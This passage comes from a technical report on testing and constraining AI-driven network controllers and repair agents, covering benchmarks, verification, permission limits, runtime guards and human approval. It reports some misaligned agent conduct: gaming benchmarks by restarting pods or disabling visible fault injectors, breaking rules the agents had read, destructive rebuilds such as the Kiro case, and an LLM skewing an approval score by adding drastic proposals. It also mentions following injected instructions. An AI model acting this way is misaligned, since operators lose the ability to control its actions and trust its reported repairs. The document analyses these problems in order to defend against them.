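Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reach a conclusion in *CCLab* that seems to contradict ReGuard's. They trained adversaries to make a congestion controller waste capacity by varying the bandwidth of an emulated link between 1 and 96 Mbps, with a limit on how abruptly it could change. They also penalised the adversary if queues became shorter than normal, because sending less also shortens queues, and that would be a trade-off rather than a failure. The table compares the share of capacity each controller used under random bandwidth with its share under the most damaging of the six adversaries.

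| Controller | Type | Random bandwidth | Worst adversary | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canopy | learned | 89.69% | 82.72% | 6.97 |
| Orca | learned | 95.58% | 83.45% | 12.13 |
| Vegas | rule-based | 65.16% | 48.42% | 16.74 |
| Illinois | rule-based | 98.69% | 80.25% | 18.44 |
| Cubic | rule-based | 94.50% | 75.68% | 18.82 |
| LP | rule-based | 85.58% | 55.95% | 29.63 |

The learned controllers lost least. This is compatible with the ReGuard results, partly because the two studies tested different learned controllers, but mainly because they used different baselines. Chen and colleagues compare each controller with its own normal performance, while Hè and colleagues compare it with the best that any alternative achieves in the same conditions. Vegas uses only 65% of the capacity even without an attack, so its regret relative to Illinois would already be large. Hè and colleagues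 also searched for weaknesses only in learned controllers, so their figures don't show that hand-written ones are safer.

The ranking in CCLab also depends on the choice of measure. On the bandwidth patterns that an adversary developed against Cubic, average queuing delay was 79 ms for Canopy and 72 ms for Orca, the two learned controllers, compared with 46 ms for Illinois, 44 ms for Cubic, 33 ms for LP and 17 ms for Vegas. Neither learned controller used as much of the link as Illinois did. Chen and colleagues reasonably chose utilisation as the target because most of this traffic consists of bulk transfers, but an operator whose customers mainly make calls could prefer Cubic based on the same runs.

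The adversaries also missed some of the worst conditions. The one trained against Cubic reduced Cubic's utilisation only to 86.79%, while the one trained against Vegas reduced it to 75.68%. A team that runs its own search should therefore also test scenarios developed against other controllers.

### Proving properties of a trained policy

A search tries out individual scenarios, so it can always miss one. Formal verification covers every input within a range. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, state what they want to prove as a symbolic property:

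for all x in X and all s between l and u: f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

Here x is a set of measurements, s is a small change to them, and π(x) is the action the controller chooses. The function f compares the actions chosen with and without that change, and d is the largest acceptable difference. If f is the absolute difference, the property is robustness: a small measurement error must not cause a large change in the action. If f keeps the sign of the difference, the property is monotonicity. For example, a rise in measured throughput must not lead to much lower video quality.

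Pensieve chooses among six quality levels, and the researchers set d to three levels. Their tool, diffRL, gives the inputs x and x + s to two copies of the trained network and lists the forbidden pairs of outputs. The throughput property has six such pairs, including level 6 from the first copy and level 2 from the second. A solver (a program that searches for values meeting a set of mathematical conditions) then looks for an input that produces each pair. Any such input is a counterexample that disproves the property. If the solver shows that none of the six pairs can occur, it has proved the property. If it finds no answer within ten minutes, the result is inconclusive.

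The outcome depended heavily on how much of each measurement's range the researchers included. For Pensieve, the solvers settled most questions when the range was 60% or 80% of the full one, but many more stayed open at 100%. Aurora, a congestion controller, gave the clearest result:

| Property of Aurora | 70% of each input's range | Full range |
|---|---|---|
| Small measurement errors don't reverse the rate change | proved by all three solvers | refuted by one, unresolved by two |
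| More acknowledged packets don't turn an increase into a decrease | proved by all three solvers | refuted by one, unresolved by two |
| Lower latency doesn't turn an increase into a decrease | proved by all three solvers | refuted by one, unresolved by two |

The proof for Aurora covers 70% of the range of each of its nine inputs, which is only about 4% of the possible combinations (0.7⁹ ≈ 0.04). In those combinations every measurement is moderate, whereas trouble often starts when one of them is extreme. Many of the excluded combinations may never occur, but the 70% figure does not measure the share of situations in which Aurora is safe.

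The counterexamples may be more useful to an engineer than the proofs. CMARS, a controller that divides radio capacity among groups of mobile users, can give a group up to 30 blocks of capacity. In a nearly idle network, it gave one group 3 blocks, but it gave the same group 29 when the inputs changed by no more than a thousandth of their range. A test on recorded traffic would probably have missed this jump.

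In the work on Pensieve, some properties that the solvers had proved no longer held after further training, so a proof is valid only for the exact version that the team verified. A network with about a quarter of the parameters earned nearly the same reward and left the solvers with about 45% fewer unanswered questions, so a team that wants proofs should pick the smallest model that performs well enough.

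As Zangooei and colleagues point out, a controller that always takes the same action satisfies these properties trivially. A controller that puts the valley's only cell to sleep every night, regardless of the measurements, is both robust and monotonic. To catch it, someone has to specify the property "no input leads to this cell sleeping", and anyone who thinks of that could also have put it in the objective. Formally checking the property is still useful when the training method only discourages an action, because the check shows whether the controller can still take it.

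These proofs also do not cover what happens to the network after the decision. Hè and colleagues judged verifying Sage's throughput intractable, because the model would have to include the operating system, the queues and the changing link as well as the neural network.

When verification fails, the usual answer is a bare "no", and the team has to retrain without knowing whether it is getting closer. Canopy, one of the learned controllers in CCLab, gets around this by verifying during training. Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, describe what appears to be an earlier version of the method. It builds on Orca, which adjusts the amount of data that Cubic would keep in transit by a factor of between a quarter and four. At each training step:

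1. The verifier takes a whole range of measurements and calculates an interval [p, q] that contains every output the network could give for them.
2. It compares this interval with the permitted one, [l, u].
3. The training program adds the distance between the two intervals to the reward, so that getting closer to compliance pays off.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller's output must not exceed 0 when queues are long. The verifier calculates that the output could reach 0.4, then 0.1 after more training. A pass-or-fail check fails the controller both times, but the smaller distance from the limit shows that it has improved. A controller that passes the check complies for that range of measurements, but one that fails might still behave correctly, because the calculated interval of outputs may be wider than the real one.

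Yang and colleagues report that the 95th-percentile queuing delay of their controller, Canopy, was up to 78% lower than Orca's at comparable utilisation. Chen and colleagues found the opposite when they ran both controllers without interference on bandwidth traces from the Canopy study. Canopy's 95th-percentile delay was 45.5 ms and Orca's was 12.5 ms, although Canopy also used more of the capacity (94% compared with 81%). The versions and trained properties may differ between the studies, and "up to" describes the most favourable case. Still, an operator that cares about delay should measure it directly rather than infer it from a certificate. Canopy's method also adds compliance to the reward as one goal among others, so training can give up some compliance for throughput. The certificates cover large parts of the input range but not all of it.

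### Benchmarks for repair agents

These proofs can't cover an LLM agent that repairs faults, because it can type almost any command. Developers instead test such agents on benchmarks by breaking a system on purpose and checking whether the agent fixes it. But an agent can also exploit the benchmark's objective.

Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) report in *SREGym* that a script that only restarts pods, the smallest units of software that Kubernetes manages, is credited with solving 8 of the 18 repair problems in ITBench, an earlier benchmark. The restarts clear the alert without fixing the defect. In ITBench and another benchmark, AIOpsLab, the program that causes the fault also runs as a visible pod, so an agent could find it and switch it off.

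SREGym consists of 90 problems on live cloud applications, and its designers closed these loopholes in three ways:

- They introduce actual defects, such as a wrong port number in a configuration. Tools that only simulate symptoms, for example by dropping packets, leave the agent nothing to repair except the tool.
- They hide the programs that inject the faults behind a proxy, so the agent can't see them.
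- They check the live system and not the alerts. The defect has to be gone, and the application has to be healthy again, for instance with users' requests succeeding.

The restart script would fail on the wrong port, because the number would still be wrong after every restart.

Clark and colleagues tested three agents with language models from early 2026. The agents repaired between 40.4% and 78.5% of the faults, but did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks lacked. Without background disturbances, Claude Code, a coding agent, both diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older benchmarks but only 28.2% of the new ones. The paper describes two agents' runs on a problem in which a disk returned intermittent read errors, and neither examined the disk.

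Agents that misdiagnosed a fault still fixed it in 22% to 62% of cases, so a successful repair didn't always mean that the agent had understood the fault. Sometimes the agent noticed that the failure persisted and tried something else, as a good engineer would. In other cases it applied a familiar remedy to a familiar symptom, and the remedy happened to work. A buyer should therefore ask what share of faults an agent both diagnosed and repaired correctly, which was between 26.7% and 60.7% for these agents.

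SREGym tests the repair after the agent declares it finished, so it mostly doesn't measure damage done along the way. An agent that deleted and rebuilt a customer-facing system, as the Financial Times' sources say Kiro did, could pass if everything worked at the end.

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measures that damage separately from the agent's score. In this benchmark, about sixty faults hit a cloud application within an hour, with around six active at any time. The agent gets a turn every two minutes and sees only a growing list of alerts. For each fault, it earns a third of a point each for grouping the right alerts, locating the cause and making a lasting repair. The benchmark measures damage by counting the agent's changes outside the part of the system that the fault could affect. It also reports the amount of failed or slow user traffic as a percentage of the amount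 in a run where nobody intervened. A figure above 100% means that users had a worse time than if the agent had done nothing. The table shows five of the nineteen combinations of method and model.

| Method and model | Score out of 100 | Faults repaired | Changes out of scope | User harm compared with no action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep-agent, Kimi K2.5 | 41.3 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 92.1% |
| Runbook (fixed rules, no model) | 33.5 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 111.0% |
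| RAG, Kimi K2.5 | 23.5 | 0% | 1.5% | 150.5% |
| OpsMem, GPT-5.6 Luna | 21.0 | 0% | 0% | 77.4% |
| ReAct, GPT-5.6 Luna | 16.3 | 0% | 34.9% | 100.8% |

The best method scored 41.3, and a set of fixed rules came second. The methods repaired almost none of the faults, partly because the benchmark removes each one after 4 to 12 minutes. In one run, Claude Code identified the affected service, made three unsuccessful attempts and then found the right remedy two minutes before the fault ended, too late for it to take effect. The researchers also kept the cost below $8 a run, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do with a larger budget.

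It matters more to a buyer that the two safety figures don't follow the score, or each other. RAG located 39.8% of the causes and rarely acted out of scope, yet harm to users was 150.5% of what it was with no agent. Confining an agent to the affected services evidently doesn't make its actions there harmless. The harm figures are noisy, however. One method, ORBIT, apparently made no changes, which should have left harm at 100%, but it measured 92.8% with one model and 98.6% with the other. Keep-agent's 92.1% could therefore be chance, while RAG's result is harder to dismiss.

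### Shadow mode and small live trials

In shadow mode, the controller makes decisions from live measurements but only logs them, while the existing system continues to run the network. If one of those decisions would put a valley's only cell to sleep, an engineer can find it in the log after the first night and reject it before anyone loses coverage.

That entry is hard to spot. A controller that decides on 2,000 cells every 15 minutes makes 192,000 decisions a day, and reviewing a random sample isn't enough. If engineers review 600 random decisions and object to none, they can be 95% confident that they would object to fewer than about 0.5% of the total, which could still be almost 1,000 decisions a day. It makes more sense to review only the decisions that differ from the existing system's, group them by cell and start with the cells that have no overlapping neighbour.

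Rare conditions take patience. If a condition occurs at random, on average once every T days, the chance of seeing it at least once in t days is

1 − e^(−t/T)

To have a 95% chance of encountering a condition, a shadow run has to last about three times the average interval between its occurrences. That means three months for a condition that occurs once a month and three years for one that occurs once a year. Few teams will wait that long. Teams can instead schedule the trial to include known dates such as New Year's Eve, and feed the controller recordings of past storms and cable cuts, along with the scenarios from a worst-case search.

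Shadow mode can't show the consequences of a controller's decisions, however long it runs. Another system is running the network, so the controller never has to respond to conditions that its own decisions created. In the earlier example of two controllers that both moved traffic to an empty third link, each controller's log would show a sensible plan to use spare capacity, but not the combined effect of the two plans.

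A small live trial, often called a canary, fills part of this gap. The controller takes over a few sites while similar sites stay with the old system for comparison. The team can then see whether dropped calls, complaints and repeat visits by technicians change. The results depend on which sites the team picks. If one cell in 200 is the only coverage for its area, a random trial of 20 cells has a 9.5% chance of including one. A 95% chance would require about 600 cells, too many for a small trial. The team should therefore choose some unusual sites deliberately and check the shadow log for those sites first, because a mistake there could leave people unable to call for help.

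Adding test sites shortens the wait to observe a condition only if it strikes sites independently, as a power supply failure does. Testing twenty sites for 30 nights gives 600 chances to see such a failure. A regional storm hits all twenty sites at once, so adding sites doesn't shorten the wait to observe one.

Some problems appear only after the trial, when the controller runs everywhere. When 5% of cells follow a new sleep policy, most of the neighbours that take over their traffic still follow the old one and are awake. Once every cell follows the new policy, those neighbours may be asleep too. If the team expands the policy in stages and pauses after each one, it has a chance to notice this while most of the network still runs as before.

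### Choosing measures for the test

Both kinds of trial fail in the same way as the offline tests if the team judges them by the controller's own KPIs. In a live trial of the valley controller, energy use and the dropped-call rate would both fall, and the team would extend the trial to the next district. The trial needs at least one measure that the controller wasn't trained to improve and that still works when people have no service. The team could make test calls from fixed points at night, or count the phones that were connected in the evening but not at midnight.

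It helps if someone who didn't write the objective chooses these measures, so that the writer's false beliefs don't carry over into the test. Colleagues who answer complaints or send out technicians are good candidates.

A good measure also becomes less reliable if a team uses it too often. Suppose a flawed controller has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck. If the team retrains and retests until a version passes, the chance that a flawed one gets through within ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the team also adds the measure to the reward after a failure, the measure becomes one more proxy for the controller to optimise. To avoid this, a team can keep one or two measures out of development and check them only when deciding on the release.

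## Limiting what the system may change

A controller can pass every test and still find an unintended optimum in a situation the tests didn't cover. Operators therefore place checks between the controller's decisions and the equipment. Each check covers something different, so a bad change can pass several of them.

In a hypothetical example, a town receives its internet traffic over three parallel 100 Gbps links, A, B and C. A dirty connector on A corrupts one packet in 10,000. The controller is set to minimise the number of corrupted packets, so it proposes to drain A, moving all its traffic to B and C. In OSPF, a common routing protocol, each link has a cost. Routers use the path with the lowest total cost and can split traffic evenly between paths that tie. All three links have a cost of 10, and raising A's to 1,000 leaves it idle.

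| | Noon, 120 Gbps | Evening peak, 210 Gbps |
|---|---|---|
| A in use | 40 Gbps on each link, 4 Mbps corrupted | 70 Gbps on each link, 7 Mbps corrupted |
| A drained | 60 Gbps each on B and C, nothing lost | 105 Gbps each for B and C, 10 Gbps lost |

In the evening, draining A prevents 7 Mbps of corrupted traffic but causes 10 Gbps to be dropped, over a thousand times as much. The score stays perfect because packets that exceed a link's capacity are dropped rather than corrupted. Engineers would drain A for half an hour at noon to clean the connector, but they would not leave it drained overnight.

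### Credentials and scope

The first barrier is the set of permissions on the controller's router account. Suppose the operator has 2,000 routers and the account works on only 50 of them. On those 50, it can read all measurements but change only the routing weights of 300 listed links. The controller then can't delete a configuration or restart a router, even if doing so would improve its score. Both sides of the Kiro dispute described an account with far more access than its task needed.

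An account with limited permissions also stops the controller from resetting A's error counter, which would improve the score without repairing anything. It doesn't stop the drain, because the controller must be able to change link costs to do its job.

*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 sources, defines levels of autonomy by such permissions. Each level specifies the tools an agent may use to read, the tools it may use to make changes, and the checks it can't bypass. The survey finds that the evidence is fairly strong for agents that read and diagnose, but much less complete for agents that change configurations.

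The router or a separate gateway has to enforce the limits. A rule that exists only in an LLM agent's instructions is weaker, since agents in Unfinished-Bench broke rules they had read. Text an agent retrieves can also contain hidden instructions from an attacker, and an account with few permissions limits the damage if the agent follows them.

### Allowed actions and values

Within its scope, the controller may still have several ways to act. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026) proposes detailed rules for LLM-based systems that repair network devices. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit, and not an adopted standard. It is also past its stated expiry date, but operators can still compare its list of limits with a supplier's.

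The agent may perform only actions that appear both in a fixed catalogue written by the developer and on the operator's allow list. A block list overrides both, and the agent can't edit any of the lists. The language model only makes suggestions and has no access to the device. Some targets are off limits, including the interfaces that engineers use to manage the equipment. Autonomous repair is off by default, and an operator must change two settings to turn it on.

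Each action also has a risk level. By default, the agent may carry out low-risk and medium-risk actions alone, while high-risk ones need a person's approval. Applied to link A, and assuming that the operator has allowed every single-step action, the rules give this result:

| Action | Classification in the draft | May the agent do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Reset A's error counter | low risk | yes |
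| Shut A down | medium risk | yes |
| Raise A's cost to 1,000 | high risk | no |
| Drain A, change its settings, then restore traffic | several dependent steps | no |

The draft's defaults therefore stop the drain but allow two worse actions. Resetting the counter could hide the fault if the software checks total errors rather than the error rate. Shutting A down overloads B and C in the evening, just as the drain does, and also removes A as a backup. If a digger cuts a duct that B and C share, a drained A can still carry 100 Gbps, but the town is offline if A is shut down.

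Smith and Pai rate a cost change as high risk because it permanently changes the network's state, but a shutdown that nobody reverses lasts just as long. An operator can correct for this by leaving shutdowns and counter resets off the allow list. Any ranking of actions by risk needs to be checked for similar inconsistencies, because an optimiser that can't use one action may reach the same score with another.

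Limits on values are good at catching malformed commands. The draft accepts OSPF costs from 1 to 65,534, rejects commands aimed at "all peers", and recommends human approval for the maximum cost of 65,535, which has a special meaning in the protocol. But a small change in a value can have a large effect. Raising A's cost from 10 to 11 diverts as much traffic as raising it to 1,000, because B and C have lower costs in both cases. Limiting cost changes to one point at a time therefore wouldn't protect the town.

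### Separating the proposal from the commit

The next barrier takes away the controller's power to put its own decision into effect. It submits a proposal, and a person or separate software decides whether to commit it to the network. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Network Automation to Trustworthy Autonomous Networking in the LLM Era*, make this the first of four requirements that operators should place on LLM-based automation:

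1. The part that generates proposals has no authority to commit them.
2. Proposals come in a form that software can check against data formats, policies, safety invariants and reachability.
3. The system introduces changes in a controlled way, monitors them and can recover if the results differ from what it expected.
4. Records link each request to its inputs, checks, actions and results.

These requirements should hold across equipment from different suppliers, and the system should fail safely when measurements are missing or an instruction is ambiguous.

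Zhang and colleagues, several of them at Nokia Bell Labs, conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support giving LLM agents direct, end-to-end authority over a live network. They profile 15 systems built around language models, and by their approximate scoring, 14 only advise or need human approval to act. The exception is Confucius, which its developers say they have run in production for two years. It can carry out routine procedures, but it verifies and validates a workflow before any step that may change the network.

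Separation alone doesn't stop the drain, because the proposal passes if the committing software checks only the format and the account's permissions. Requiring the proposal to include its assumptions and the conditions for undoing it, as Zhang and colleagues recommend, helps more. For link A, it might read: "Traffic into the town is 120 Gbps. B and C stay below 80%. Undo if either exceeds 80%." An engineer who knows that traffic reaches 210 Gbps every evening would see the problem at once.

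This barrier also takes time, so it suits changes that can wait seconds or minutes. A radio controller that decides every few milliseconds can't submit each decision for approval, so its operator has to rely on value limits and a runtime guard.

### Checking invariants and rehearsing the change

Software that decides whether to commit a change can first calculate the change's effects. Configuration analysis takes the routers' settings, works out where they would send traffic after the change, and compares the result with the operator's invariants. Three invariants could apply to the town:

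- The town stays reachable. Both draining A and shutting it down pass.
- The town stays reachable if any one link fails. Both pass again.
- The town stays reachable if a digger cuts any one duct. The drain passes, but the shutdown fails, provided that the operator's records correctly show B and C in the same duct.

Invariants can stop an unintended optimum even if nobody thought of it while writing the objective. If an operator requires every inhabited area to keep coverage, the check rejects putting the valley's only cell to sleep, however high the reward. But an invariant protects only what somebody has written down, and none of the three above prevents the evening overload.

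To catch that, the operator needs a limit on load and a forecast of traffic, which a digital twin can supply. *Network Digital Twin based Architecture for AI driven Network Operations* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), another expired Internet-Draft, proposes testing configuration changes first in the "risk-free environment" of a twin. The test itself can't disturb customers, but the operator still can by acting on a wrong result. For example, with traffic from noon, the twin shows B and C at 60% of capacity, and the drain passes an 80% limit. With traffic from the previous evening, the twin shows each needing 105%, and the drain fails.

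A twin can also be out of date. Zhang and colleagues warn that a twin that no longer matches the live network gives a false sense of reliability. If the operator moved C to a 50 Gbps line last week and the twin still has it at 100 Gbps, even the result for noon is wrong.

*Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) distinguishes predicting the likely effects of a controller's action from deciding whether the action should go ahead under current conditions. A digital twin does only the first. Somebody has to choose which conditions to simulate and which results to reject, and both choices can leave out the same things the objective leaves out.

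### Limits on rate, blast radius and speed of rollout

A change that passes these checks may still be wrong, so the next barriers limit how much damage it can do. Smith and Pai set the following rate limits for each agent:

| Limit | Default | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per hour, all targets | 5 | 20 |
| Changes to one target in 24 hours | 3 | 5 |
| Irreversible changes to one target in 24 hours | 1 | 2 |
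| Retries for one problem before a person takes over | 3 | 5 |

The agent must count changes from stored records so that a restart doesn't reset the limits. The limits would quickly stop two controllers from moving the same traffic back and forth. They wouldn't prevent the drain, which is a single change, or protect the valley, where the controller changes the cell only twice a day, to put it to sleep and to wake it.

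The limits also apply to each agent separately. An operator with an agent on each of its 2,000 routers could see 10,000 changes an hour without any agent exceeding its default limit. A limit for the whole network matters more if all the agents share a flawed objective. The draft would help in some of these cases by requiring an agent to pause repairs when it detects two or more critical signs of unstable routing at once, so that it doesn't interfere while the network finds new paths.

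Blast radius is a more direct measure of possible damage than the number of changes. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026), the software estimates it before each action. It identifies the services and customers that a failed action would affect, checks that the remaining equipment can take over, and looks for other work in progress that could make a failure worse. Actions above a set threshold go to a person. These checks would stop the drain if C were due for maintenance that afternoon. Otherwise the drain would pass them at noon, because B and C together have 120 Gbps to spare and A carries only 40.

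A staged rollout can reveal the evening problem without a forecast. Some equipment can split traffic unevenly, so the operator could first halve A's share and wait a day. At the evening peak, A would carry 35 Gbps and the other two links 87.5 Gbps each, up from 70. Half the change would use more than half of the spare capacity, so the second half would not fit. If the operator completed all the stages between noon and one o'clock, the rollout would reveal no problem. Each stage has to last long enough to include the conditions that matter, so staged rollouts are poorly suited to urgent faults.

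### A runtime guard with a simple fallback

A runtime guard keeps checking after the change. The classic design is the Simplex architecture, which Belter and Głąbowski describe as a possible model for networks. An advanced controller normally makes the decisions, while a monitor checks for unsafe behaviour and switches control to a simpler controller if it finds any. The advanced controller can be too complicated for engineers to verify, as long as they understand the monitor and the simpler controller well.

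For the town, the fallback could be the usual setting, with equal costs on all three links. The rule might be that if B or C exceeds 90% of capacity, the monitor restores A's cost to 10 and blocks further changes to it for 24 hours. When traffic passes 180 Gbps in the early evening, B and C each carry more than 90 Gbps. The monitor restores A's cost, the load evens out at about 60 Gbps per link, and the town gets through the peak without losing traffic. The 24-hour block stops the controller, which still has the same objective, from draining A again within minutes.

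This guard is the first barrier that stops the harm even if nobody foresaw the evening peak. It works because congestion shows up in measurements that the objective did not include. A guard that monitored only corrupted packets would never have intervened. In the valley, the guard would need the same night-time test calls as a live trial.

A guard can also do damage if its measurements are wrong. During the AWS outage of October 2025, automatic failover removed working equipment because the health checks were unreliable. The fallback therefore has to be safe even when the guard activates it by mistake. Equal costs are a safe fallback when all three links work, but not when a technician has just unplugged A.

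### The missing layer between controllers

Belter and Głąbowski worry mainly that an approval can stop being valid without anyone noticing. Suppose the operator limits links to 80% of capacity and approves the drain at noon for an hour, because B and C will be at only 60%. At half past twelve, another controller moves 50 Gbps of a neighbouring region's traffic onto the town's links, which have enough nominal capacity for it. B and C now carry 85 Gbps each, which is over the limit. Both decisions were acceptable when the operator's software checked them, but nothing checks the first one again after the second.

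In their survey, Belter and Głąbowski find no general mechanism for this problem. They propose an assurance layer that stores the assumptions behind every approved decision, monitors them and reassesses the decision when one changes. For the drain, the main assumption is that traffic into the town stays below 160 Gbps. The layer would detect that traffic had risen to 170 Gbps and could then delay the second change, reverse the first or give one controller priority.

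Their paper presents an initial architecture and a formal model, which have not yet been evaluated experimentally. Obtaining the assumptions is probably the hardest part, since a neural network doesn't output the conditions under which its decision is valid. The layer also has to complete any reassessment within a second to keep up with fast radio applications such as xApps. Until such a layer exists, operators can get some of the same protection by giving approvals an expiry time and letting only one controller change a given group of links.

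### Google's cooling controls

The best-known industrial example of several barriers in a row comes from data-centre cooling. Google (2016) reported that machine learning from DeepMind had cut cooling energy by up to 40%. At that stage, the software made recommendations and data-centre managers decided whether to follow them. In 2018, Google let the system control the cooling at several data centres directly, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018).

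Cooling Post describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

1. Software in the cloud collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions will affect energy use.
3. The software picks the actions that use the least energy within a set of safety constraints.
4. The data centre's local control system verifies these actions before carrying them out.

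The separate local check can catch a faulty instruction even if the cloud software caused the fault. But both checks detect only violations of the limits they contain. If neither had a limit on humidity, for example, an action that saved energy by letting the air get too damp would pass both.

ITOps Times reports eight safety mechanisms and quotes Google's assurance that the system remained "under the expert supervision" of its operators. ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reports that people could also take over if an action looked too risky. Such a takeover is safe only if the ordinary cooling controls are ready to run without the AI, so they play the same role as the simple controller in Simplex.

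ITPro reports savings of around 30% under direct control. The safety limits may not explain the ten-percentage-point difference, because "up to 40%" is a maximum and the two figures may cover different sites and periods.

Most of the evidence about the system is now old. Data Centre Magazine (2026) still describes it as running and repeats the 40% figure. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls Google's 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark but cautions that reported savings aren't always comparable and may be a poor guide to what another operator can achieve. The 2016 figure doesn't show how well the system performs today or whether Google still uses the same safeguards.

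Cooling also suits this design fairly well. A large building warms up slowly, so a five-minute cycle leaves time to correct a mistake, and temperature sensors directly measure most of what the operator wants to protect. Network operators can have much less time to react, because a router can divert a town's traffic within seconds.

### A claim of zero critical incidents

Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking division, makes the strongest safety claim for a system with barriers like these. The paper describes cooperating AI agents that diagnose and repair faults in the network of "a major cloud provider". The agents resolve over 90% of well-understood types of incident without human help, act unnecessarily in fewer than 5% of cases and have caused "zero critical incidents".

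The only source for these results is Malik's own paper, which cites no outside check. It gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of actions, and puts the length of the deployment at "multiple months". The number of actions matters a great deal. After n independent actions without a critical incident, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n:

| Actions without a critical incident | Highest rate still plausible |
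|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

Indosat processes 126,000 anomalies a month. If a system took that many actions and 0.3% of them caused critical incidents, there would be almost 380 such incidents a month. Malik's result doesn't show whether the actual rate is that high or very low.

Malik's claim of "zero critical incidents" also doesn't rule out harmful actions that passed verification. Malik explains it by saying that the safeguards kept all potentially harmful actions "from reaching production without appropriate verification". The system automatically rolled back "a small percentage" of actions, so some did go wrong to some extent. Malik says that these rollbacks all succeeded in time and that unnecessary actions never visibly affected customers, but doesn't define "critical" or give the percentage.

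One weakness of the design is that it can record an unintended optimum as a success. A planning agent writes the criteria for success, and a verification agent compares the result with them. For the town, the criterion might be "no corrupted packets on A". The drain meets this immediately, and if the monitoring period ends before the evening, the system records a success. Such successes also help the agents gain more authority, since Malik bases promotion partly on the share of incidents resolved and the time taken. Frequent rollbacks and human overrides count against promotion, but they happen only if somebody or something notices the harm.

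A buyer can't use the claim to estimate risk, though that doesn't mean the system is unsafe. Malik's checks on redundancy and concurrent work are sensible, and a cloud provider may have commercial reasons to keep its incident counts private. A supplier that makes a similar claim should be able to provide the number of actions by type, its definition of a critical incident and the number of rollbacks, preferably confirmed by someone outside the team.

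### What tight limits cost

The simplest way to protect the town is to forbid the controller to drain links. Suppose the fault on A gets worse and corrupts 20% of its packets. At noon, this ruins 8 Gbps of traffic, and draining A would save all of it with no downside. Under the ban, customers have to wait for an engineer to drain it.

A limit on the result is better than a ban on the action. If no link may exceed 80%, the controller can drain A at noon but not in the evening. Even this rule sometimes blocks the right decision. At the evening peak, the faulty link ruins 14 Gbps, while draining it would lose only 10 Gbps. At that load, draining A does less harm than leaving it in service whenever its error rate is above about 14%.

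Smith and Pai accept such losses. They argue that waiting for a person generally does less harm than a wrong repair, so an uncertain agent should do nothing. Belter and Głąbowski give more weight to autonomy and warn that excessive restrictions limit its benefits. The right choice depends on how quickly a person can respond and how well the controller's measurements capture the possible harm. A firm ban makes sense for coverage in a remote valley, where the measurements are poor. A limit on the result wastes less for the load on three links, which routers measure all the time.

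Allow lists have a similar drawback, because engineers usually fill them with actions they already know. Google's cooling software recommended strategies that hadn't occurred to the people running the data centres, according to Trellis' *Why Google is ready to entrust energy management to AI*. Google evidently didn't see these surprises as a reason to stop, since it later gave the system direct control. Limits on individual settings allow such discoveries because the controller can still combine permitted values in new ways. Some of those combinations could be harmful, so operators also need to check the overall result.

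Operators can measure how often their limits block useful changes. The draft recommends a notification every time a safeguard blocks an action, and engineers can review a sample of these each month. If they would have approved 150 out of 200 blocked changes, the limit is probably too tight or based on the wrong measure. If they would have approved only five, the limit is working as intended, though it might be worth adding exceptions for cases like those five.

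## Human approval and override

When a change exceeds a limit, the software can pass it to an engineer, who approves, rejects or corrects it. Engineers have little time for this, so the operator has to choose which changes they should review. The operator also needs a way to stop the controller when a change goes wrong anyway.

### Deciding which actions need a person

GuardedAct, a system for repairing cloud applications, uses a formula to make this choice. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, describe four steps:

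1. A language model reads a diagnosis of the fault and proposes several repairs from a fixed list of five types.
2. A simulation tries each repair on a copy of the application and estimates its blast radius, B. This is roughly the number of services the repair would slow down or break, with busy services counting for more than quiet ones.
3. The software calculates a confidence score for each repair.
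4. Repairs that score 0.6 or more run automatically, and the rest go to a person.

The score is

confidence = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident. The reversibility score r runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how easily someone could undo a given type of repair. Cai and colleagues set r using 30 recoveries they had labelled by hand.

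| Type of repair | r | Runs unattended if B is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration rollback | 0.90 | 100% of Bmax |
| Rate limiting | 0.45 | 73% of Bmax |
| Traffic shifting | 0.30 | 57% of Bmax |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of Bmax |
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax |

Suppose draining one part of an application would affect 40 services, all busy enough to count fully. If another proposed repair would affect 100, Bmax is 100, so the drain scores 1 − (40/100) × 0.8 = 0.68 and runs without human approval. If the drain is the only proposal, Bmax is 40, so it scores 1 − (40/40) × 0.8 = 0.20 and goes to a person for approval.

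The drain does the same damage in both cases. It scores better in the first only because the list includes a worse proposal, even if nobody ever carries that one out. A relative measure can rank the proposals for one incident, but it can't show whether any of them is safe. A drain that affects 400 services also scores 0.68 if the worst proposal would affect 1,000. Yet a drain that affects a single service goes to a person if it is the only option. Since the language model writes the list, it can make its other proposals look safer by adding a drastic one, even unintentionally.

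Replacing Bmax with a fixed number solves most of this problem. If the operator sets it to 50, the drain that affects 40 services scores 0.36 whatever else is on the list, and a drain that affects one service scores 0.98. A configuration rollback still needs a separate cap on B. Under the original rule, a rollback never scores below 0.90, so it runs unattended however many services it would disrupt.

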